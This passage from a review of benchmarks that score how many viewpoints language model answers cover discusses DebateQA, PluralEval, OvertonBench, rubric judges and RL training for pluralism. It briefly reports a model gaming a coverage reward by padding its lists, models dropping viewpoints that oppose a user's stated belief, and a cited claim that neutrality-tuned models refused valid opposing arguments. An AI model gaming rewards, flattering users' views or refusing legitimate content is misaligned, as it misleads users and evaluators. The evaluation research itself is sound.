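Here *yᵢ* is the *i*th token of the partial answer (a token is a word or part of a word), *N* is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The perplexity is 4 if the small model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 8 if it gives every token a probability of 1/8, so a lower score is better. The paper's formula adds up the perplexities of all the partial answers to a question, but the reported scores are low enough that they are probably averages.

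To test the method, three annotators compared answers from five models to 100 of the questions, two at a time. The researchers turned these preferences into a human ranking and calculated how closely each automatic method reproduced it. Xu and colleagues give these rank correlations in the version they published in 2026:

| Method | Model used for scoring | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
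| Perplexity of the partial answers | GPT-2 | 0.825 |
| Score from 1 to 5, after the model writes out evaluation steps | GPT-4o | 0.706 |
| Direct score from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | 0.692 |
| Word overlap with the partial answers (BLEU) | None | 0.667 |
| Number of viewpoints in the answer | GPT-4o | 0.398 |

The result is a good argument for giving the scorer written viewpoints, because GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, is tiny compared with GPT-4o. Even simple word overlap with the partial answers came close to GPT-4o's direct scores. But the list of viewpoints isn't enough by itself, since three other ways of comparing answers with it reached only 0.45–0.54.

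The poor result for counting viewpoints is less informative than it looks, because a count captures only breadth and the annotators judged more than that. They were told to favour answers that covered many angles, acknowledged the controversy and supported each viewpoint with specific evidence. Their ranking therefore reflected overall quality on debatable questions, and a high correlation with it doesn't establish that perplexity measures coverage alone.

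The method has other weaknesses as a measure of coverage. The score has no separate term for validity, so a model can add a baseless viewpoint without a direct penalty. A sentence that expresses no viewpoint, such as a closing question to the reader, can affect the score even though human readers would probably ignore it. Entries within a list can also overlap. Of the three partial answers on birth order, one denies any meaningful effect on the "Big Five" personality traits and another denies any effect on four of those five, so an answer that makes this point gets credit for it twice.

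The lists also omit some valid viewpoints. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for important, valid viewpoints that appeared in models' answers but not in the partial answers, and found them in 9% of GPT-4o's own answers and 3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For example, one model's answer included the point that giving animals legal personality might make it harder to manage their populations. Annotators could give credit for that point, but the perplexity score could not reflect it.

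Xu and colleagues separately checked whether an answer stated that its question was debatable. Even Qwen2 0.5B, the weakest of the twelve models on the perplexity score, did so in at least 79% of its answers, so stating that a question is debatable is evidently much easier for a model than explaining why.

### Longer answers score higher

In the DebateQA results, models that write longer answers tend to score better. The twelve models' ranking by average answer length is almost identical to their ranking by perplexity score, with a rank correlation of 0.97. GPT-4o wrote the longest answers, averaging 434 tokens, and had the best score, 3.07, while Qwen2 0.5B wrote the shortest, averaging 72 tokens, and had the worst, 6.56.

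Models that wrote about the same amount often had similar scores. Llama 3 70B averaged 432 tokens and scored 3.09, almost the same as GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2 7B averaged 252 and 255 tokens and scored 4.09 and 4.18. There were exceptions, such as Phi-3 small, which wrote slightly more than Gemma 2 9B but scored 3.50 to Gemma's 3.12. These comparisons are also weaker evidence than an experiment that held length fixed, because the models only happened to write similar amounts.

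Another DebateQA experiment suggests that a model's score depends partly on its default style. Xu and colleagues gave five models 200 questions with a plain prompt, then with one that asked for a detailed treatment of a debatable question. All five scored better with the second prompt, and the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 1.29 to 0.79. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from fourth place to second. Its answers in the main test had averaged only 199 tokens, so it seems to have ranked low there more because its default answers were short than because it couldn't produce the viewpoints.

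Longer answers can score higher on coverage without the judge favoring length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored answers against written criteria. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as the other's, and the two families' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that the judges rewarded answers for meeting the criteria, not for their length. The answers were short, at roughly 230 and 520 characters, so the result may not extend to essays.

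Judges can nevertheless treat length as a sign of quality. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) divided answers into five equal groups by length. Average scores from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 stayed about the same across the groups, but the lowest scores they gave rose considerably as answers got longer. Human ratings showed no such pattern. A long answer that misses most of the viewpoints might therefore score higher than it should, particularly if the judge gives one overall mark instead of checking for each viewpoint.

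Longer answers don't always have higher coverage. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Qwen2.5-72B wrote the longest answers in its family but covered no more than the version with 7 billion parameters. In the same study, a newer Llama model wrote about half as much as an older one (64 words instead of 125) and included 49% fewer facts, but its coverage was only 20% lower. Many of the older model's extra facts must have contributed little to coverage.

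The simplest precaution is to report average length beside coverage. An evaluator can also give every model the same word limit, which suits a case like the councillor's, where the reader has time for one page. But a limit changes what the test measures. With only 60 words, a model would score best by naming all six viewpoints without explaining any, while the councillor might prefer three with reasons. Testing models both with and without a limit is useful because leading in both cases is stronger evidence of breadth than leading only when length is unrestricted.

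### PluralEval and WildSCOPE

Mundada and colleagues returned to explicit matching and took viewpoints from ordinary online discussions. Their evaluation method is PluralEval, and their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads from three communities. Two of the communities discuss economics and politics. In the third, Am I the Asshole, people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they behaved badly.

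PluralEval first breaks each comment into atomic opinions, which each make only one point. If a resident wrote, "The turbines would wreck the fishing, but at least we'd stop burning gas," the method would extract one opinion about fishing and one about gas. It then groups similar opinions from the whole thread and summarises each group as one viewpoint in a reference list. Finally, a model judge decides which viewpoints the answer entails.

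Splitting comments into opinions before grouping them helps because one comment often contains several viewpoints, sometimes opposing ones. It also lets the evaluator estimate how much support each group of opinions has. PluralEval assigns each comment's Reddit vote score to the opinions in it, then adds up the scores in each group.

Mundada and colleagues told a reviewer that they don't pool separate answers, but ask the model once for a set number of different opinions, such as ten potential opinions on a situation. The coverage score therefore measures how many viewpoints a model can list on request. A model that does well on PluralEval could still give a narrow answer if the town's councillor simply asked whether to replace the power station. DebateQA's main test is closer to measuring which viewpoints a model includes without being asked, because its prompts gave no hint that a question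 was debatable.

### When the user reveals a belief

Mundada and colleagues used this method to test whether coverage depends on what the user seems to think. They chose threads with enough contradictory viewpoints, because they could only detect that a model had left out opposing views if the list contained some. They then compared coverage with and without a statement of the user's belief in the prompt. Coverage fell when the prompt included the belief, and the models disproportionately left out viewpoints that opposed it.

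Suppose a model gives residents who favour the wind farm only the three viewpoints for it, and residents who oppose it only the three against. Each answer covers 3/6 of the list. If an evaluator pooled the answers before scoring them, coverage would be 6/6, and the model would look pluralistic even though it gave each resident only one side. Calculating coverage separately for each stated belief, and for a neutral version of the question, avoids this problem.

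A stated belief also affected the models' estimates of popularity. In another test, a model had to choose which of two opinions from a thread had received more votes. To check whether tiny differences in votes had distorted the results, the researchers also tested random pairs from Am I the Asshole that were at least ten votes apart. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% when the prompt stated a belief. These figures measure judgments of popularity, not coverage, but they are a reason not to ask a model to estimate the shares in a weighted score, especially when the user has taken a side.

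### What the reviewers questioned

In the paper's public reviews, reviewers raised doubts that apply to most methods of this kind. One pointed out that the coverage scores depend on entailment judgements that nobody had checked. In response, the researchers had two people assess 100 of the judge's decisions, split evenly between matches and non-matches. The judge's decisions were the same as theirs 80% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement on a balanced set, so this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6.

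Most of the errors were lenient. The judge had accepted opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leaves their comparisons intact because the same tendency applies to every model. That is only partly right. Let *c* be an answer's true coverage and *f* the share of missing viewpoints that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge makes no other errors, then on average:

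*measured coverage* = *c* + *f*(1 − *c*)

With *f* at 0.25, an answer that actually covers four of the town's six viewpoints scores 0.75, and one that covers two scores 0.50. The ranking is still correct, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.33 to 0.25 because the narrower answer has more missing viewpoints that the judge can accept by mistake. The ranking could also change if one model wrote more vaguely than another, since vague claims are easier to mistake for a match. This problem affects the finding about revealed beliefs less, because that finding compares each model with itself. If the judge were equally lenient in both conditions, the fall in coverage would look smaller than it was.

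The same reviewer asked whether the groups of opinions were distinct, since two could be paraphrases of each other. The researchers cited a test in which human annotators preferred the paper's groupings to those of another model-based method 65.5% of the time. This is evidence that the paper's method is better than the alternative, but some duplicates could remain, and each would give extra weight to the viewpoint it repeats.

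Another reviewer objected that PluralEval's coverage score gives rare and popular opinions equal weight. The researchers replied that most recent work on Overton pluralism does the same. They could have weighted opinions by their Reddit votes, though those votes reflect the opinions of Reddit's users, who the reviewer noted are disproportionately male.

The hardest criticism to answer was that nobody had tested whether people see answers with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that annotators would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge whether an answer covered them adequately, and they left the problem to future work. Few residents of the coastal town could judge whether an answer represents everyone there, though a skipper can tell whether it includes their own view.

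## Scoring coverage by asking people whether they feel represented

OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, scores coverage by asking people whether answers represent their own views. The researchers first tried to match answers with written viewpoints by entailment, but this failed on longer texts and on sentences that made several claims, so they asked people instead.

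### How OvertonBench works

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are on political topics such as gun control and tariffs, and come from Model Slant, a study of how much political slant Americans see in models' answers. The other 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age, and come from PRISM, a collection of questions written by people around the world.

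The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. For each question, a participant:

1. wrote their own view in 75–300 characters;
2. read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 in reply to "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?";
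3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then groups people who voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over all the questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the size of its group.

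The reference list therefore consists of groups of people, and nobody has to decide whether a sentence in the answer matches an entry. But the benchmark has no measure equivalent to validity, so a model that added two baseless objections to its answer would lose points only if they put readers off.

### Turning votes into viewpoints

The grouping algorithm comes from Polis, a system for finding groups of like-minded people in large online consultations. It repeatedly splits off people who are far from the centre of every group and merges groups that are very similar. Few people vote on every statement, so it compares two people only on the statements that both voted on. It also corrects for how much each person voted:

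*scaling factor for person i* = √(*d* ÷ *dᵢ*)

Here *d* is the number of statements and *dᵢ* is the number that person *i* voted on. Someone who voted on 15 of 60 statements gets a factor of 2. Without the correction, people with few votes would all end up near the middle and look more alike than they are.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings for each question, five times each, and kept the result with the best-separated groups. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly distinct. It averaged 0.38, so neighbouring groups often overlapped. The researchers also checked the groups against people's votes. On average, people agreed with 85% of the statements from their own group and disagreed with 6%, compared with 49% and 38% for statements from other groups. Some of that gap was inevitable, because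 the algorithm had formed the groups from the same votes.

Group size is a bigger concern. Some of the settings allowed groups of one, and the published results suggest that these were common. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 groups, and their reported shares fit a total of 61 respondents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two groups that together contained 50 people, which leaves 11 people for the other 11 groups, or one each. The plain score gives each of those one-person groups as much weight as a group of dozens.

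A sample of 60 can also miss a viewpoint. If 40 of the coastal town's 10,000 residents fish for a living, a random sample of 60 has only about a one in five chance of including any of them. An evaluator who wanted their view in the reference list would have to recruit them deliberately. An evaluator would also have to recruit people outside the United States, whose views OvertonBench doesn't include. Among the studies that met their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani found none that tested Overton pluralism separately for different countries or subgroups.

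### What the models scored

The researchers adjusted the scores for differences in difficulty between questions. These are the adjusted scores based on people's ratings:

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions | All 60, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
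| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.429 |

Every model's score in the first column is above 0.169, the score for an answer that covers exactly one viewpoint per question. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score is 0.687, so a reader of all eight answers would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints. Even 0.687 may overstate coverage, because a group of one counts as covered if its only member gives a 4 or 5 to any of the eight answers.

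The differences between models are small. In the first column, only Gemma's score differs from the average by more than chance would easily explain. DeepSeek V3 comes first, but its lead is within the margin of error.

The order also depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the PRISM questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the PRISM questions. DeepSeek V3 leads overall largely because the benchmark has three PRISM questions for every political one. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would come first and DeepSeek V3 fourth. In an earlier workshop version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini was the most pluralistic of the same eight models.

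Scores were generally higher on the PRISM questions, which produced an average of 7.1 groups, than on the political questions, which produced an average of 9.6. A developer would learn little about how well a model covers disputes about energy policy from an average score based mostly on questions about family, work and religion.

### Why the largest group can go uncovered

An answer that covered only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to beat that, with 0.530. This seems odd, since the models covered more than one viewpoint on average, but it can happen when they cover several small groups and miss the large one. Suppose 60 residents of the coastal town rate an answer as follows:

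| Group | People | Average rating | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the wind farm because of the climate | 36 | 3.9 | No |
| Worries about household bills | 15 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Wants to protect the fishing grounds | 6 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Wants to wait for cheaper batteries | 3 | 2.7 | No |

The plain score is 2/4, or 0.50. The weighted score is (15 + 6)/60, or 0.35. Covering only the largest group would have given a weighted score of 36/60, or 0.60.

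The largest group narrowly misses the threshold even though most of its members may feel represented. Its average would be 3.9 if 12 people gave a 5, 12 gave a 4, eight gave a 3 and four gave a 2. Two thirds of the group would have chosen "mostly represented" or better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' formal definition requires only that a majority of a viewpoint's holders feel represented, so this answer would satisfy the definition but miss the average rating threshold used to test it.

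The researchers suggest that people in a large group often disagree about whether an answer represents the view they share. Averaging also makes the threshold harder for large groups to reach. If people give ratings of 3, 4 and 5 that average 3.8, one person will often give a 4 or higher, but the average of a group of 40 will almost never reach 4. Larger groups in the study gave slightly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.25 between size and rating), but evidently not high enough to reach the threshold reliably.

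The two scores can therefore differ widely on a single question. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight groups, for a plain score of 0.50, but those four groups contained only 7% of the respondents. On the question about conversion therapy, it covered two of 13 groups, but they contained 82% of the respondents.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9. The top three models on the full benchmark stayed the same, but the order below them was less stable. Kendall's tau between the new and original rankings was typically 0.64, which means that about five of the 28 pairs among the eight models swapped order. The rankings within each set of questions were steadier, with a tau of 0.84 or above.

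### What a representation rating measures

Stray and colleagues argue that OvertonScore always improves as a model adds perspectives, and so doesn't account for the reader getting annoyed or tired. The formula does work that way, but the ratings that go into it may fall when an answer adds a perspective. A resident who wants the wind farm might give a 5 to an answer that makes only the case for it, and a 3 to one that adds the case against. If enough of the group reacted this way, adding a perspective would lower the measured coverage.

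Stray and colleagues' own results suggest that some readers do react like this. Compared with answers that took the reader's side, balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10% on average. On abortion, however, they lowered approval among conservatives by 26%, which the researchers attribute to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that the issue did not have two sides.

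Participants in the study also rated whether the answer included their view. This rating correlated strongly with ratings of approval, fairness and bias, and the researchers conclude that all of them capture much the same underlying attitude. If the same is true in OvertonBench, a representation rating of 4 may partly mean that the participant liked the answer. For example, a skipper could give a low rating to an answer that accurately states the fleet's objection, because the answer also praises the turbines.

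The ratings are still useful because they can detect when an answer mentions a viewpoint so feebly or dismissively that nobody who holds it would recognise it, which a checklist would miss. But a low OvertonScore has at least two possible causes: the answer left a view out, or it included the view in a way that didn't satisfy the people who hold it.

### Coverage and perceived neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the negative correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality by comparing their scores with those from Model Slant, where people judged pairs of answers for political slant. Only seven models appear in both studies.

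A correlation of −0.41 among seven models has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.89 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship, or a moderate tendency for broader models to seem more neutral. Using more questions would make each model's score more precise, but only adding models would narrow this interval much.

With so few points, a single model can also have a large influence on the result. For example, o4-mini had clearly the highest coverage on the political questions and was the second most slanted model on Model Slant's leaderboard. All seven models in the comparison leaned towards the Democrats to some degree.

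Some later work treats the finding as much firmer than it is. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to organise model evaluations, says Poole-Dayan and colleagues "proved" that pluralism is often at odds with standard safety alignment. It adds that models optimised for neutrality often refused to present valid opposing arguments. In their comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test safety training or count refusals. They call the correlation moderate and write only of a potential trade-off.

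Stray and colleagues collected ratings that cast some doubt on whether the trade-off is general. Participants who felt that an answer included their view also tended to rate it as fair and unbiased. Each participant gave all of these ratings for an answer at once, so a general liking for the answer may explain much of the agreement. Still, the ratings cover 1,600 answers, so they are better evidence of how readers respond than a comparison of seven models.

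### Predicting the ratings with a model

Repeating the study for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. They gave the model a participant's written view and that person's ratings of seven of the eight answers to a question, and it predicted the person's rating of the remaining answer. Because of the cost, they did this only for the 15 political questions.

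Gemini's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Rounding the average of the person's seven other ratings, without a language model, gave an error of 0.70. Copying the person's rating of the most similar answer gave 0.72. Gemini was only slightly more accurate than these simple methods, and most of its accuracy evidently comes from using information about whether a person tends to give high or low ratings.

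The pilot study supports this interpretation. On 250 ratings, Gemini's error was 1.05 when it saw only the person's written view and 0.59 when it saw only their other ratings. The automated version can therefore score a new model on questions where people have already rated other answers, but it can't replace people on a new question. To use it for the power station, an evaluator would first have to ask residents to rate several answers.

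The rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions and recalculated the scores. In each round, the other seven models kept their human ratings, so most of the ranking could hardly change. The paper also lists the score that the predictions gave each model:

| Model | Score from people | Score from predictions |
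|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The rank correlation between these two columns is only 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first. Without that model, the correlation is 0.68. The 0.88 is therefore a fair guide to how well the predictions work when a developer adds one new model to a set that people have already rated, but a poor guide to how well they would rank a whole set of new models.

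Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend the automated version only as a first filter, followed by a human study of the models that pass. If a developer had used it to choose the best four of these eight models, three would have been among the four that people rated highest, compared with an average of two if the developer had chosen at random. The automated version would also have ranked Claude first, ahead of six models that people rated more highly.

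The researchers used the same method to predict scores for three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188. The paper ranks these predictions alongside the original eight models' scores, which came from people. Grok 4 ranks second, just behind o4-mini, and Gemini 3 Pro ranks last. Both positions are uncertain because the method's predictions were 0.06 too low for o4-mini and 0.10 too high for Claude.

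### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

A coverage score can also serve as a training target. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to present several perspectives without being explicitly asked to. Reinforcement learning assigns a numerical reward to each answer a model writes and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

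Their training data contain about 31,000 situations, such as playing video games when there is no work to do, with at least five perspectives on each. A language model wrote most of these perspectives, and people reviewed them. Many were near-duplicates, so the researchers filtered those out and used another model to write replacements where too few perspectives remained. This raised the share of situations with no redundant perspectives from 48% to 91%.

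The models first learned from examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. In the reinforcement stage, a small program compared the list with the reference perspectives and accepted a match only if each was the other's closest counterpart. This prevented a model from getting credit twice for one reference. The reward had three parts:

*reward* = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

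An answer that matched three of five references, repeated nothing and followed the format perfectly would get 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. The algorithm drew several answers to each prompt and compared every reward with the group's average:

*advantage* = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage became more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

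When Fu and colleagues removed the uniqueness reward, the model exploited the coverage score. Its answers kept growing during training, because a longer list had more chances to match a reference. With the reward in place, length levelled off, and coverage on the researchers' own test was about the same.

Fu and colleagues then tested the models on all 60 OvertonBench questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash predicting how each participant would rate the answers. They compared their trained models with the same models when a prompt asked for several perspectives:

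| Model | With a prompt for several perspectives | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.441 | – |

Training helped every model that received it. On the researchers' own test, the trained Qwen3 8B scored 47 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 39. That test used the same kind of perspectives as the training data, which would favour the trained models. On viewpoints from real people, the trained models lost their lead over GPT-5.4, though Qwen3 8B came close to it.

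The prompted models may also have been at a disadvantage because their prompt asked for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented perspectives. These are angles on a topic, whereas OvertonBench scores how well answers cover people's viewpoints. Asking for the main positions people hold, with their reasons, would have made the comparison fairer.

### How a changed prompt affects comparisons

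Fu and colleagues also changed the question that the judge answers. The original question was whether a participant would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which Fu and colleagues think favours answers that take one side. Their question is whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view, and they tell the judge not to penalise an answer merely for including others. They acknowledge that this changes what the benchmark measures, and describe their test as an adjusted setting, not a direct replacement for the original.

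Suppose an answer about the power station gives two sentences to the loss of fishing grounds and eight to the benefits of wind. A skipper might give it a 2 because most of it argues against the fleet. Under the new prompt, a judge could give it a 4 because the fleet's objection is there and easy to find. The new question is arguably closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires an answer to include every reasonable view, even if some readers dislike the answer as a whole. But it returns the method to checking whether a written viewpoint appears in an answer, which OvertonBench was designed to avoid.

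The judge also had less information, because Fu and colleagues' prompt contains the question, the participant's written view and the answer, but not the participant's ratings of other answers. Those ratings were the most useful input in the original pilot, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.94 points with only the written view and 0.64 when it also saw the ratings.

Scores from the two versions therefore can't go in one ranking. On the political questions, the trained Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.387, while o4-mini, the previous leader, scored 0.358 in the original study. The higher score doesn't show that Llama is better, because the judge, its inputs and the question it answered had all changed. Comparisons within Fu and colleagues' results are safer, since the same judge scored every model with the same prompt. Connecting the two sets of results would require scoring the same answers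 with both prompts. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, which here would mean asking participants separately whether an answer includes their view and whether they feel that the answer as a whole represents them.

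## Rating breadth with a rubric

Deep research systems are AI tools that search the web and write a report on what they find, often several pages long. Evaluators rarely have a reference list of viewpoints for such a report, or a panel of residents to read it. They usually ask a model judge to score it with a rubric that often includes breadth. This method is cheap and works for any question. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of evaluating a report this way at $0.50 to $1, while the experts who checked its method spent an average of an hour and a half on each report.

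### Three forms of rubric

Suppose a model answers the coastal town's question like this:

> The decision would have environmental effects. It would also affect the local economy. There are technical challenges to consider as well.

The answer names all three angles on the town's list but contains none of the six viewpoints, so a councillor would learn almost nothing from it. Its score depends heavily on how the evaluator writes the rubric. The simplest form asks for one overall score:

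> How well does this answer cover the relevant perspectives? Give a score from 1 to 5.

The judge has to decide which perspectives are relevant and what a 3 means. A judge who looks for missing topics might give this answer a 4, and one who looks for arguments might give it a 1, even though both followed the instruction.

A scale with described levels leaves the judge less freedom:

| Score | Description |
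|---|---|
| 1 | The answer treats the question from one angle |
| 2 | It treats the question from two angles |
| 3 | It treats the question from the environmental, economic and technical angles |
| 4 | It also gives a reason on each side under at least one angle |
| 5 | It gives a reason on each side under all three angles |

The three-sentence answer now gets a 3, a decent score for an answer with no content. The scale can also rank a better answer below it. A reply that gave good reasons on both sides about bills and calm spells, but ignored the environment, would fit the description of a 2. Described levels work well only if answers tend to improve in the order the evaluator expected.

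A checklist avoids that problem by splitting the judgement into yes-or-no items and taking the share of yeses as the score:

> 1. Does the answer address the environment?
> 2. Does it address the economy?
> 3. Does it address technical matters?

The answer scores 3/3. But the evaluator could have written these items instead:

> 1. Does the answer give an environmental reason to replace the gas station?
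> 2. Does it give an environmental reason to keep it?
> 3. Does it give an economic reason to replace it?
> 4. Does it give an economic reason to keep it?
> 5. Does it give a technical reason to replace it?
> 6. Does it give a technical reason to keep it?

On the longer checklist, the same answer scores 0/6. This checklist is almost a reference list, except that any reason of the right kind counts. An evaluator who had never heard about the seabirds could still use it, and could adapt it to another town's question in a minute. But a bad reason counts as much as a good one unless the checklist also includes an item on whether the reason is sound.

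### Who chooses the criteria

Even a rubric that names no perspectives affects which ones count, because someone has to interpret words such as "relevant" and "necessary". Benchmark developers have tried to make the criteria more specific, either by writing new ones for each task or by writing one detailed set for all tasks.

DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks, takes the first approach with a scoring method called RACE. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reuses and describes the method. RACE scores a report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. For each task, it generates weights for these four dimensions and detailed criteria within them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scores the report against a reference report.

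Breadth belongs mostly under comprehensiveness, whose weight changes from task to task. Suppose a report on the power station gets 4 out of 10 for comprehensiveness and 8 for everything else. If comprehensiveness has a weight of 0.4, the weighted average is 6.4. If it has a weight of 0.1, the average is 7.6. Changing the weights makes sense, since a policy question needs more breadth than a narrow technical one, but readers then can't interpret the total without seeing the weights.

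The generated criteria need the same scrutiny. A language model might write criteria about lifetime costs and grid reliability but none about fishing, so a report would lose no points for ignoring the fleet. This is a realistic worry, because Spangher and colleagues found that models rarely raised the safety concerns that dominated labour unions' comments. A reference report with the same gap wouldn't reveal the omission either. An evaluator could reduce the risk by publishing the criteria and asking a few residents what is missing before scoring.

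Han and colleagues chose a fixed rubric so that scores would be comparable across tasks. They drew on 80 reporting standards from 20 fields to write 101 items, which a judge applies to reports on 50 tasks. The 66 "coverage" items concern whether a required part of the report is present and complete, and the 35 "quality" items concern how well the writer carried it out. (Coverage here does not refer to a reference list of viewpoints.) The judge scores each item from 1 to 10 or marks it as not applicable.

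A rubric item used for every task has to be general. One of DEER's items reads: "Multiple stakeholder perspectives or contextual viewpoints must be included where essential." The judge must decide whether a particular perspective, such as the fishing fleet's, is essential.

Han and colleagues had experts write guidance for each task, listing what a good report should contain, because the judge may lack this knowledge. The guidance for a report on a planning algorithm has 12 points, one of which is that the report should include an example where the algorithm fails to converge at the expected rate. Guidance for the town might include "The report explains which fishing grounds the wind farm would close."

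This guidance made the largest difference when Han and colleagues compared five model judges with experts:

| What the judge received | Rank correlation with experts | Pairs of reports in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall assessment | 0.59 | 68% |
| Broad dimensions | 0.62 | 77% |
| Detailed items as well | 0.59 | 76% |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.71 | 84% |
| *One expert compared with another* | *0.74* | *79%* |

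Splitting the dimensions into detailed items brought no improvement by itself. The items did help, though, because agreement also fell when the researchers removed them and kept the guidance. The results suggest that an evaluator with limited time should work out what the answer ought to contain rather than divide "breadth" into finer criteria.

The evidence is limited because the comparison used 45 reports, three for each of 15 tasks, and the researchers calculated each task's correlation from only three reports before averaging. The judges' 84% also looks better than the experts' 79% partly because the researchers compared the judges with the average of two experts, which is steadier than one expert's opinion.

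More importantly for breadth, the experts gave each report a single score for overall quality, so nobody checked whether the judges' scores for perspectives were right. The case for RACE has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues write that the scoring methods they reused agree with experts better than experts agree with one another, but they don't report agreement on comprehensiveness separately.

### How much breadth counts towards the total

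A rubric can include breadth and still give it very little weight. DEER has a "perspective balance" category for whether a report includes related perspectives and opposing views without favouring one side. This is one of three categories in "ethics and compliance", which is one of seven dimensions. DEER takes plain averages at each level, so perspective balance makes up 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/21 of the total score.

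The item on stakeholder perspectives falls under a different part of ethics, which covers safety and impact. It shares a criterion with three other items, and DEER combines the four like this:

*criterion score* = ½ × (average of coverage items) + ½ × (average of quality items)

Suppose a report on the power station discusses the side effects of wind power in detail but ignores everyone affected. The judge might score coverage of side effects 9 and coverage of stakeholders 1, and give both quality items a 7. The coverage scores average 5 and the quality scores average 7, so the criterion score would be ½ × 5 + ½ × 7 = 6, which DEER describes as "good".

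When every item applies, the stakeholder item makes up at most 1/84 of the total. If a report dropped from 10 to 1 on that item and on everything under perspective balance, its overall score would fall by no more than 9/84 + 9/21, or about 0.54 points out of 10. Such a small weight is defensible for the tasks in DEER, which experts adapted from a set of very difficult academic questions, many of them in mathematics and science. A report on a planning algorithm, for example, has few stakeholders. But a council choosing a system to brief it on the power station should check the separate score for perspective balance, because a one-sided report would barely lower the total.

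Some rubrics for technical fields don't score breadth of viewpoint at all. Chebbi and Kolade (2025), in *Towards EnergyGPT*, adapted a small open model to questions about energy and used model judges alongside human experts to evaluate the answers. Their prompt asks for a score from 0 to 10 on each of seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the judge considers |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the answer addresses the question and its key parts |
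| Correctness | Whether facts and figures are accurate |
| Technical level | How much engineering detail it contains |
| Scientific level | Whether it uses sound physical principles |
| Explainability | How easy it is to understand |
| Conciseness | Whether it avoids wordiness but includes the important points |
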